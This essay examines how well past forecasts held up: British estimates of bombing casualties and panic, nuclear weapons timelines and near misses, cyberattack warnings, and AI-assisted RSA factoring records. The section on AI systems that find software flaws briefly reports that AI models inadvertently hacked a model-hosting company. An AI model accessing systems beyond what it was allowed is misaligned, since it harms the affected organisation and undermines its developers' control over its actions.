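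Politicians added to the fear. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Two years later Churchill predicted that bombing would drive three or four million Londoners into the countryside. Officials had even less evidence about panic than about deaths. In thousands of government papers, Titmuss found almost no evidence that the fear of collapsing morale was based on more than instinct. In 1938 a committee of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which would have meant three to four million cases within six months.

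Bloch had made a similar mistake when he assumed that nervous city dwellers would not endure a long war. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that the bombing there had caused no marked rise in severe mental illness. According to a 1950 review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator, psychiatrists found their consulting rooms deserted when Britain was bombed.

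### What the forecast changed

The government prepared for mass casualties and panic. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, and in April 1939 it sent local authorities a million burial forms. The Home Office considered mass graves and lime, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month. London's police asked for 17,000 soldiers to control crowds leaving the city. The government also planned to evacuate mothers and children, but according to The Spectator's review, only 45 percent of the expected number left under the official scheme at first.

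Fear of bombing also affected diplomacy. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had flown home over London and imagined a German bomber taking the same course. Churchill later wrote that ministers had to picture "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter" if they quarrelled with Hitler. Chamberlain had other reasons to avoid war, including a small army and a sincere hope for peace, so we can't tell how much the forecast mattered. A German air force study from the same month concluded that Germany still lacked the means to defeat Britain from the air.

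Officials overestimated deaths and gave too little thought to people who would survive but lose their homes. A ton of bombs on a large city typically forced 80 people out of their homes temporarily and another 35 permanently. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless at some point, and the authorities were unprepared for them. Officials had estimated damage to houses, but mainly for insurance and compensation. Because they expected mass deaths, they had planned for hospitals and burials, but many more people needed somewhere to sleep.

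### Measuring what a bomb does

The missing mechanism was how an explosion injures people. Before the war the government had paid for years of research on gas but had been unwilling to fund similar work on high explosives. The anatomist Solly Zuckerman and the physicist J. D. Bernal helped fill this gap for the Ministry of Home Security. Zuckerman exposed animals to explosions and found that they could survive much stronger blast than many people had assumed. Surveys of bombed streets showed that flying fragments and collapsing buildings caused most injuries. The danger therefore depended heavily on where people were and what protected them.

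Measurements of this kind make it possible to replace a fixed multiplier with a rough model. If $\rho$ is the number of people per acre and $A$ is the area, in acres, within which one ton of bombs injures or kills the people present, then

$$\text{casualties per ton} = \rho A$$

In early 1941 the casualty rate was about 20 per ton in parts of London with more than 40 people per acre, and 2.9 in parts with fewer than five. Both figures suggest that $A$ was around half an acre. At that value, a ton of bombs would cause 50 casualties only where about 100 people lived on each acre. The London area that most worried the planners had about 9 million people in 750 square miles, or 19 per acre.

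Shelters and evacuation reduced the casualties in 1941, so $A$ would have been larger in an unprepared city. But even if $A$ had been twice as large, a ton falling in an area of average density would have caused about 19 casualties. A raid on the crowded centre would have caused more casualties per ton, but that rate would have dropped as people left or took shelter, which the fixed multiplier did not allow for.

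The new research also had limits. In June 1940 Bernal and his colleague Frank Garwood predicted the effects of a raid by 500 bombers on Coventry. A later government book claimed that the German attack that November had confirmed their forecast exactly. But Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part, and that they dropped half as many bombs as Bernal and Garwood had assumed. If the predicted damage and casualties matched the outcome, the forecast underestimated the effect of each bomb by a factor of two. It also ignored homelessness.

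Knowing more about explosives did not help people predict how bombing would affect morale. In 1942, Bernal and Zuckerman directed a survey of Hull and Birmingham that found no breakdown of morale after heavy raids. That March, Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had used figures from the same research to argue that destroying German homes would break the people's spirit. The data supported his assumption about how many houses a ton of bombs would destroy, but not his conclusion about how the occupants would react.

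### Was it prudent to prepare for the worst?

Titmuss defends the planners because they had a duty to consider the worst that might happen, and could not know that the bombing would begin a year after the war did or be much lighter than expected. The evacuation and shelters they prepared also saved lives, which is part of why the casualty rate was low. As with the gas masks, a forecast can turn out wrong partly because people acted on it to protect themselves.

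This is a good defence of spare hospital beds. Suppose that lacking a bed when someone needs it does nine times as much harm as leaving one empty. The government should then keep adding beds until the chance of needing the next one falls to 10 percent. That may be many more beds than it expects to use. But the calculation requires a range of forecasts, with a probability for each. The Air Staff's experts knew their figures were speculative, but the departments that used the figures came to treat them as facts.

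This defence of high estimates is weaker for other decisions. A government that overestimates the bomber may build too many shelters, but it may also give in to a threat that the enemy cannot carry out. Britain was also preparing to bomb other countries, and a high casualty rate is not a cautious assumption for planning attacks, because the attacker's best case is the defender's worst.

Britain's bombers soon disappointed those who had put their hopes in them. On the night of 15 May 1940, Britain sent 96 aircraft to attack industrial targets in the Ruhr, and only 24 crews claimed to have found them. Wang (2026) argues in *Understanding Optimism* that Britain's faith in bombing was not irrational, given the theories and technology of the time. But the RAF had done little before the war to find out how often its crews could find a target in the dark, though it could have tested this.

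## Nuclear weapons before and after the physics was known

The officials who forecast the bombing of London assumed that bombs would contain chemical explosives. H. G. Wells (1914) had already imagined airmen dropping "atomic bombs" on Paris and Berlin in his novel *The World Set Free*. Real atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki 31 years later. Nobody knew how to make such a weapon until physicists worked it out between 1939 and 1941, so we can compare what forecasters could learn about the same event from a story, from expert opinion and from a known mechanism.

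### Atomic energy before fission

Wells based his physics on the work of the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had studied radioactivity with the physicist Ernest Rutherford. In the novel, a professor holds up a bottle with 14 ounces of uranium and says that it contains at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. Splitting every atom in the bottle would release about seven times as much. Nobody then knew how to release the energy quickly, so Wells invented an element, Carolinum, whose bombs erupt like small volcanoes for weeks or even years.

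Wells set the decisive discovery in 1933 and the war in 1956. In a 1921 preface he admitted that the story's misses "far outnumber the hits", and that he had delayed the war partly to give chemists time to make their discovery. A reader in 1914 could have learned from the novel that atoms held enough energy for a terrible weapon, but not whether or when anyone would release that energy.

The history of explosives was even less help, because earlier explosives relied on chemical reactions, which don't change the nucleus of the atom. Grace suggests that people understood that nuclear weapons were possible only after they were worth developing on a huge scale. This is true of how to release nuclear energy, but scientists had been discussing the energy itself in public for more than 30 years.

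Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, collected these discussions. The best-known remark is Rutherford's. In September 1933 he said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge was talking moonshine. He had a good reason. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (MeV, a unit of energy for particles), but only about one proton in 100 million caused one. If each proton carried 1 MeV, then

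$$\frac{\text{energy out}}{\text{energy in}} = \frac{17}{10^8 \times 1} \approx \frac{1}{6{,}000{,}000}$$

This mechanistic evidence against one method was correct, but it did not apply to neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus easily. Rutherford said in 1936 that neutrons opened new possibilities if someone could produce them efficiently. But such qualifications were often omitted. According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, the journal *Nature* described hopes of power from atoms, without qualification, as "the merest moonshine". The post also mentions the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a new weapon. In about 1930 Rutherford did tell a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, though Badash and colleagues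 cannot tell whether he was serious.

Other experts disagreed with one another. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that practical atomic energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned. In his Nobel lecture the year before, Frédéric Joliot-Curie had predicted explosive chain reactions. The Russian physicist Lev Landau gave the most useful answer in 1934. He thought charged particles would not work, but that everything would change if someone found a reaction that was started by a neutron and released more neutrons. A forecaster would have known from this which discovery to watch for, but could not have calculated a probability.

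Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, had reached the same idea in 1933, after reading about Rutherford's speech. He patented it and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would work, and none of the ones he considered, such as beryllium and indium, worked. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Before the discovery of fission, a forecaster would have been right to take Szilard's idea seriously but still assign a low probability to a bomb within ten years.

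Two physicists also argued from the age of the Earth. Rutherford told a friend that if atoms could disintegrate in this way, it would have happened long ago. In 1939 Otto Frisch briefly concluded that a chain reaction was impossible because uranium deposits still existed. French scientists discovered in 1972 that chain reactions had occurred in a deposit at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago, but had run slowly and not exploded. The survival of natural deposits could not show what would happen to purified uranium, because it does not occur in nature.

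### What fission added

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Frisch and his aunt, the physicist Lise Meitner, realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process called fission. Each fission releases about 200 MeV, tens of millions of times as much energy as a typical chemical reaction between atoms.

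Expert opinion changed within weeks. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first gave a supposed proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on a screen, and he was soon talking about bombs. Szilard cabled the Admiralty, asking it to ignore his letter. In March and April 1939, experiments in Paris and New York showed that fission was the reaction Landau had described. They found between 2 and 3.5 new neutrons per fission, close to the modern figure of about 2.5.

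If each fission causes $k$ further ones on average, the number of fissions in generation $n$ is

$$N = k^n$$

When $k$ is below 1, the reaction dies out. When $k$ is 2, about 80 generations are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium, and with fast neutrons this takes less than a millionth of a second.

Whether $k$ exceeds 1 depends on the size of the lump. Neutrons escape through its surface, while fissions occur throughout its volume. As a sphere grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which new neutrons exactly replace lost ones. A bomb can therefore consist of two pieces, each safe on its own, and a device that brings them together.

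Ordinary uranium was a poor explosive, though, because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Bohr suggested that slow neutrons were splitting the rare form, uranium-235. Slowing the neutrons down would help the reaction, but the uranium would then blow itself apart after releasing about as much energy as ordinary explosives. According to *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026), people at the time thought a weapon would need several tons of natural uranium. After 1939 the forecast depended on whether there was a better way to make a bomb.

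### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

By early 1940 Frisch was working in Birmingham with Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist. They asked what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* concluded that about 600 grams would be enough for a chain reaction and that a bomb might weigh about a kilogram. The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is actually 46 kilograms.

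Most of the error came from one number. The fission cross-section, $\sigma$, measures how large a target a nucleus presents to a neutron, and physicists give it in barns. Frisch and Peierls calculated that the critical radius was 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. That distance is inversely proportional to $\sigma$ and to the density $\rho$, so

$$\text{critical mass} \propto \frac{1}{\rho^2 \sigma^3}$$

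Because $\sigma$ is cubed, a moderate error in it produces a much larger error in the mass. Frisch and Peierls assumed 10 barns. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) gives the modern value as 1.2 barns and traces their figure to a Paris measurement of something else. An American measurement from 1939 implied about 0.4 barns, but they seem not to have known about it. The table applies their formula to each value.

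| Source of the cross-section | Barns | Critical mass by their formula |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls's assumption | 10 | 0.6 kg |
| Physical size of the nucleus | 1.7 | 120 kg |
| Modern value | 1.2 | 350 kg |
| American measurement of 1939 | 0.4 | 9,400 kg |

With the right cross-section, their formula would have given a critical mass more than seven times too high. They had also assumed that neutrons do not bounce off nuclei, although bouncing keeps more of them inside the sphere, and had underestimated the metal's density. Both mistakes raised their estimate of the critical mass, partly offsetting the main error.

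Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the analysis "fundamentally sound" despite its low estimate of the critical mass. This is fair, but the memorandum supported some of its conclusions better than others. If fast neutrons split uranium-235 and each split releases more than two neutrons, some amount of uranium-235 must be explosive. Whether an aircraft could carry that amount depended on the cross-section, and the evidence available in 1940 was consistent with any amount from less than a kilogram to more than nine tonnes.

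Frisch and Peierls called the critical size the "only uncertainty", warned that a larger one would make the bomb harder to build, and said that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle it. The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to investigate. One member, James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, noticed that 10 barns was far above the American figure, which he suspected was too low. He began new measurements with Frisch.

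In 1941 the committee estimated that a bomb would need about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 and recommended building one. James Chadwick told American visitors that an explosive reaction was 99 percent likely if someone could produce pure uranium-235. Separating it from natural uranium took a vast industrial effort. Frisch and Peierls had imagined a plant of 100,000 tubes that would produce 100 grams a day, enough for a one-kilogram bomb in ten days. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms, which that plant would have taken 21 months to produce.

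Their estimate of the explosion's energy was much closer. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) finds that their figure, equivalent to 10,000 tons of TNT, was within about a factor of two of the yields of both wartime bombs. Errors cancelled here too, because they assumed too little uranium but expected too much of it to split. They expected a 4.7-kilogram sphere to release a tenth of its energy, the amount released by splitting 0.47 kilograms. Only 1.4 percent of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb split, but that came to about 0.9 kilograms.

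German physicists also had access to the published physics. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016) reports that Heisenberg, the leading German physicist on the project, gave figures for the critical mass ranging from ten kilograms to several tons. On 6 August 1945 he doubted that the Hiroshima bomb was nuclear, because he could not imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. About a week later he lectured fellow prisoners on a correct theory of the bomb. He could have worked out the physics earlier, but he had apparently not tried to calculate a precise value.

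The memorandum's forecasts about people were less reliable. Frisch and Peierls thought Germany might well be developing the bomb, though they added that perhaps nobody there had thought of it. Germany never came close to building one. They also thought Britain might find the bomb unsuitable because it would kill so many civilians, but in July 1945 the British government agreed to its use against Japan.

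### The first Soviet bomb

After 1945 everyone knew that a bomb could work, but American analysts could not determine from physics when the Soviet Union would have one. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum of July 1948 had given mid-1953 as the most probable date, about four years too late, and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one, so the test came before any date the agency had considered possible. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite this memorandum for their gap of at least five years. A CIA report dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

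Other Americans had forecast more accurately with less information. In 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant wrote that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. The only precedent was consistent with their estimate, since the United States had needed about three years after starting its bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore.

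The missing facts concerned ore, factories and spies. Soviet engineers found uranium in eastern Germany and elsewhere, and Stalin gave the programme whatever labour it needed. Klaus Fuchs, who worked in Peierls's group at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied closely for their first bomb. An analyst in 1948 could not have measured the effect of these advantages, but could have allowed for them by forecasting a wider range of dates for the first Soviet bomb.

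### Forecasts of many nuclear states

The error over the Soviet bomb made later forecasters less willing to assume that other countries would be slow. In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By the end of 1975 there were six, including Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, or seven if India is counted for the device it tested in 1974. Today there are nine, not counting South Africa, which built six bombs and later dismantled them.

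A simple count would have been more accurate at first. Four countries in the 18 years from 1945 to 1963 is a rate of about 0.22 a year, so a forecaster who expected the same rate to continue would have predicted

$$4 + 0.22 \times 12 \approx 6.7$$

nuclear states by 1975. But the same rate implies about 18 by 2026, twice the true number. The spread of nuclear weapons slowed, and the count does not explain why.

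One explanation is that forecasters confused the ability to build a bomb with the wish to have one. Sweden had the scientists and industry to build one and studied the idea for years, but gave it up, partly because of cost and opposition at home. Another is that American protection made a bomb less necessary for countries such as West Germany and Japan. A third is that governments acted on the warnings. Kennedy had warned of what might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. A partial ban followed within months, and in 1968 countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes.

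As with the gas masks, the outcome alone cannot show whether the warnings were wrong or helped prevent what they predicted. The histories of particular countries are better evidence. South Korea stopped its programme under pressure, which suggests that prevention worked there. Sweden's decision owed more to domestic politics, and many other countries with the necessary industry never started a serious programme. Prevention therefore probably explains only part of the error in Kennedy's figures.

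A forecaster can avoid some of this confusion by separating the warning from the forecast. Suppose the chance of 15 nuclear states is 60 percent if governments do nothing and 10 percent if they act, and that there is an 80 percent chance that they will act. The forecast should then be

$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.20$$

The 60 percent figure is still worth reporting because it is the reason to act, but it is a forecast only if nobody acts on it.

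### Eighty years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to estimate the probability of something that has not yet happened, known as the rule of succession. It assumes that an event has the same unknown probability $p$ every year, that the years are independent, and that every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 was equally likely before anyone had evidence. After $n$ years without the event, the probability that it will happen in the next year is

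$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The top integral averages $p$ over its possible values, giving more weight to those that make a quiet record likely. The bottom one makes the weights add up to 1. All 80 years from 1946 to 2025 were quiet, so the rule gives 1/82, or about 1.2 percent a year.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If we include 1945 as a year with an event, the general form of the rule, $(s+1)/(n+2)$ for $s$ events in $n$ years, gives 2/83, or 2.4 percent. The rule also implies that the chance of nuclear war was 50 percent a year before any evidence, which few people would have believed. Someone who began with an estimate of 1 percent, and gave it as much weight as a century of records, would now estimate about 0.6 percent.

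By themselves, 80 years without nuclear war rule out only high annual probabilities. If the probability were 4 percent a year, the chance of going that long without a nuclear war would be below 4 percent. At 1 percent a year, the chance would be $0.99^{80}$, or about 45 percent, and at 0.1 percent it would be 92 percent. The record therefore only doubles the odds of 0.1 percent against 1 percent, although the two rates imply very different future risks.

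The years also differed from one another. Until 1949 only one country had the bomb. The world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in the 1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000, but more countries now have them. The record is also subject to a selection effect. A war that killed nearly everyone would leave few people to study the record, so observers would tend to see a past without such a war even if the risk had been high. Most possible nuclear wars would leave many survivors, so this effect weakens the evidence but doesn't make it worthless.

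### Counting near misses

There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but analysts can study occasions when one seemed close. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, objected. In November 1979 a training programme made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, and officers checked other sensors and found no sign of one. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated five American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

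The annual probability of war is the number of near misses a year multiplied by the chance that one leads to war. Suppose there were ten in 80 years. None led to war, so the rule of succession puts the chance for the next one at 1/12, and

$$\frac{10}{80} \times \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.010$$

This is about 1 percent a year, almost the same as before. Because the number of wars is still zero, a count of near misses helps only if there is separate evidence of how close each one came.

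That evidence can change the answer a lot. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy thought the chance of war in the Cuban crisis had been between one in three and even. If it was one in three, and each of nine other near misses had a 1 percent chance of leading to war, the expected number of wars over 80 years is 0.42, which is an annual risk of about 0.5 percent. If the Cuban crisis also had only a 1 percent chance, the annual risk falls to about 0.13 percent. McGeorge Bundy, who was in the same meetings as Kennedy, later judged that the risk had been small.

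Scholars also disagree about what a near miss shows. The political scientist Scott Sagan searched American military records and found many dangerous accidents, including some caused by safety systems. He concluded in 1993 that luck had played a larger part than officials believed. Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, argued that nuclear weapons make leaders very careful, and he took it as evidence of their caution that every crisis ended without nuclear war. The 1979 alarm can support either view, because the computers failed but the officers checked other sensors.

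The disagreement would be easier to resolve if analysts knew how many independent safeguards remained in each case. If war in 1979 required three more independent failures, each with a probability of 10 percent, the chance of war was 0.1 percent, but if it required only one, such as a frightened commander starting it, the chance was 10 percent. The same fear or false belief can cause several safeguards to fail at once, especially during a crisis, so multiplying their probabilities may understate the risk.

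The list of near misses is also incomplete. The United States has released far more records than Russia or China, and India and Pakistan have released very few, so the true number is probably higher. But governments have fixed some of the faults that caused past alarms, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link after the Cuban crisis. These changes are a reason to discount the old cases when projecting the rate forward, though new systems may have brought new faults.

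## Cyberattack and code-breaking

Forecasts about computers are easier to check than forecasts of nuclear war, because there has been no nuclear war since 1945. Officials have warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s, and states and criminals have since carried out many cyberattacks, some during a major war. In code-breaking, researchers have published records for decades, so we can compare the earlier trend with the results after AI systems began contributing in 2026.

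### Two views of a digital Pearl Harbor

In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler predicted that terrorists or hostile states would not need to blow up the World Trade Center, because they could shut down the American banking system from abroad. Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, collects many such warnings. There were early sceptics too. In 1998 George Smith argued in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* that the government's evidence of American vulnerability was shaky. But the comparison lasted, and in 2012 the US military's Cyber Command set up a project to find useful analogies for its work, according to C4ISRNET's *Is 'Pearl Harbor' still a valid cyber metaphor?*

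Emily Goldman and Michael Warner, who both worked at Cyber Command, defend the Pearl Harbor analogy in a chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017). Washington was expecting war with Japan in 1941, so they do not expect a cyberattack to come out of nowhere either. They emphasize that Japan wanted to delay the American fleet, not to conquer the United States. Admiral Yamamoto hoped to gain time to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and fortify a chain of islands. Goldman and Warner argue that a state could now try to gain time by disrupting the networks that the US military uses to move its forces. By the time those forces arrived, the state might have taken territory that would be hard to win back.

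The military depends heavily on such networks. Goldman and Warner report that US Transportation Command relied on private companies to deliver 70 percent of its equipment, supplies and personnel, and handled 90 percent of its transactions on unclassified networks. A Senate investigation found that hackers sponsored by the Chinese government had entered contractors' systems at least 20 times in a year.

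But Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor did not cause the kind of delay that Goldman and Warner fear. It missed the aircraft carriers, the fuel tanks and the repair yards. In May 1942 workers there patched up the carrier *Yorktown* in 48 hours instead of the expected two weeks, in time for the Battle of Midway. Goldman and Warner think that hitting the fuel tanks and repair yards might have sent the fleet back to San Diego. They may be right, but their forecast then rests on something that did not happen at Pearl Harbor.

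Lawson argues that even if a cyberattack could bring down power, transport and communications, society would be unlikely to collapse, because the destruction of whole cities has not caused collapse in the past. Modern cities proved less fragile in the Second World War than bombing theorists of the 1920s and 1930s had expected. Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the war, and parts of Hiroshima had power again within a day of the atomic bomb. Disaster researchers have repeatedly found that panic is rare and that survivors help each other. When a blackout hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada in 2003, New Yorkers directed traffic.

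Lawson makes a good argument about panic, but a weaker one about deaths. He writes that few if any people died because of the 2003 blackout, and cites one count of 11. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later compared death records and estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. Most of the cities in Lawson's examples could also get outside help, which might be scarce if an attack hit many places at once.

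The two sides are also answering different questions. Goldman and Warner worry about a military delay, while Lawson doubts that society would collapse. Londoners' calm under bombing is weak evidence about whether a supply ship would sail on time.

### What attackers have done so far

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data on computers in Ukraine and then spread to companies around the world. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk, which carried almost a fifth of the world's containers, had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. Its chairman said volumes fell by only 20 percent because staff did so much by hand.

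Lawson would have predicted this improvisation, but Maersk was also lucky. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that the only surviving copy of a directory essential to its network was on a computer in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Without that copy, the recovery would have taken longer. Goldman and Warner warn of a "lucky hit" by an attacker, and Maersk's case suggests that luck can also greatly affect recovery.

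In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. Many drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. The rush made the shortage worse, but it was not panic in the sense that disaster researchers use, because each driver had a sensible reason to fill up.

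The war in Ukraine was a better test of the military forecast. In 2017 the political scientist James Wirtz predicted that a surprise cyberattack would accompany a conventional military operation. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before its troops invaded, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network that Ukraine's army used. Wirtz was right about the timing, and Goldman and Warner were largely right about the purpose, but the attack did not win Russia a quick victory.

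Later cyberattacks did real harm but did not change the course of the war. In December 2023, hackers shut down service for several days at Kyivstar, a mobile phone company with about 24 million customers. Russian missiles and drones did far more damage to the power supply than cyberattacks did. By mid-2024, Ukraine had lost more than half of its generating capacity to attacks and occupation. A cyberattack in December 2015, the first known to have caused a blackout, cut power to about 225,000 customers for a few hours.

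The cyberattacks may have achieved so little because Ukraine had been defending itself against Russian hackers for years, foreign companies helped it, and the government moved important data abroad. Russia may also have put less effort into hacking power stations because it could bomb them. The record in Ukraine fits both explanations. A less prepared country could suffer much more if preparation made the difference. If missiles were just the easier option, cyberattacks may matter more to a state that wants to avoid open war.

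Lawson wrote in *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States* (2020) that no cyberattack had yet come close to the predicted catastrophes. Lewis (2018), writing for CSIS, asked why none had happened after more than two decades of warnings. However, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis describe two decades of aggression growing without reversing. War on the Rocks notes that most attacks so far have been subversion or espionage, but warns that worse relations between states could change this.

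If we count from 1995, 31 years had passed without a digital Pearl Harbor by the end of 2025, and the rule of succession puts the chance of one in the next year at 1 in 33, or 3 percent. Even if the true risk had been 2 percent a year, the chance of 31 years without one would have been 53 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against forecasts that a catastrophe was imminent, but only weak evidence against forecasts that one was possible.

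### AI systems that find software flaws

Attackers often get in through flaws in software, and AI systems have become very good at finding them. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit such flaws on its own. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it compared it with fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of unusual input to see whether it fails. Fuzzers did help attackers, as some people had feared, but developers then made them a routine part of testing. By May 2025, Google's free fuzzing service had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic expected that AI would also benefit defenders more than attackers in the end, though perhaps not at first.

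The analogy is plausible because developers can test a program before they release it, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. But a fuzzer only finds failures, and turning a failure into a working attack used to take a skilled person. If AI can also do this, attackers need experts less and can act sooner. Hospitals and water companies may take months to install a repair.

A simple formula shows how much depends on repair time. If people find $\lambda$ flaws a month and users take an average of $T$ months to install the repairs, the number of known flaws still open at any time is

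$$L = \lambda T$$

If 20 flaws are discovered each month and each takes three months to repair, 60 are unrepaired at any time. If AI raises discovery to 100 a month and repairs still take three months, 300 are unrepaired. If AI also helps cut the repair time to two weeks, the number falls to about 50. Developers may eventually run out of flaws to fix, but only if new code, much of it now written by AI, does not add flaws as quickly as developers fix them.

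The evidence from 2026 is mostly about the dangerous early period. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also wrote that AI was helping defenders repair weaknesses that had built up for years. Some of the signatories sell such help, so they have an interest in both claims.

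Developers are trying to give defenders a head start. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity and at first limited its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. The head start may be short, since leading Chinese open models are only months behind the frontier. One incident and a letter are not enough to show whether attackers or defenders are gaining more. Figures on how quickly users install patches and how often attackers exploit a flaw first would be better evidence.

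### Two factoring records in 16 days

Researchers can measure progress in code-breaking much more precisely. RSA, a widely used encryption method invented in 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge, and the size of the largest one factored became a public record. A bit is one binary digit, so an 829-bit number has about 250 decimal digits.

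A French and American team factored an 829-bit RSA number in February 2020, using the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team, said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that such records are needed to decide how long keys should be. The recommended minimum key length for RSA was already 2,048 bits.

The record then stood for six and a half years. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's coding agents. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude and otherwise idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

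Neither record needed a new mathematical method. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), a Slovak-language report, Lu used a known algorithm and free software, and moved the heavy calculations to graphics processors. AI agents helped write and tune the code. The whole calculation took about 4,900 processor-days and would have cost about $414,000 at the prices Lu assumed. He estimated that the longest stage cost about a tenth as much as in earlier public work.

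To see why this was enough, we need to know how fast the difficulty grows. For the best published method, the work needed to factor a number $N$ is very roughly proportional to

$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

The table applies this formula to several sizes.

| Size in bits | Work compared with 829 bits | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | 1 | Record from February 2020 |
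| 862 | 2.6 | Record of 3 September 2026 |
| 896 | 6.7 | Record of 19 September 2026 |
| 1,024 | 200 | Not publicly factored, but some old systems still use keys of this size |
| 2,048 | about 230 billion | Recommended minimum |

Going from 829 to 896 bits takes about seven times as much work, so a tenfold saving more than covers it. But 2,048 bits takes about 35 billion times as much work as 896 bits, so reaching it would require more than ten further tenfold savings.

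The record had been low partly because few people were trying to beat it. The prize contest had ended in 2007, and rewriting specialised software for graphics processors was a lot of work for little reward. AI agents made that work much easier. The record was therefore only a lower bound on what was possible, and six years without a new one were weak evidence that 862 bits was difficult. The long wait for the Paris Gun may have had a similar cause. The public record could also be too low because an intelligence agency that beat it would have no reason to publish.

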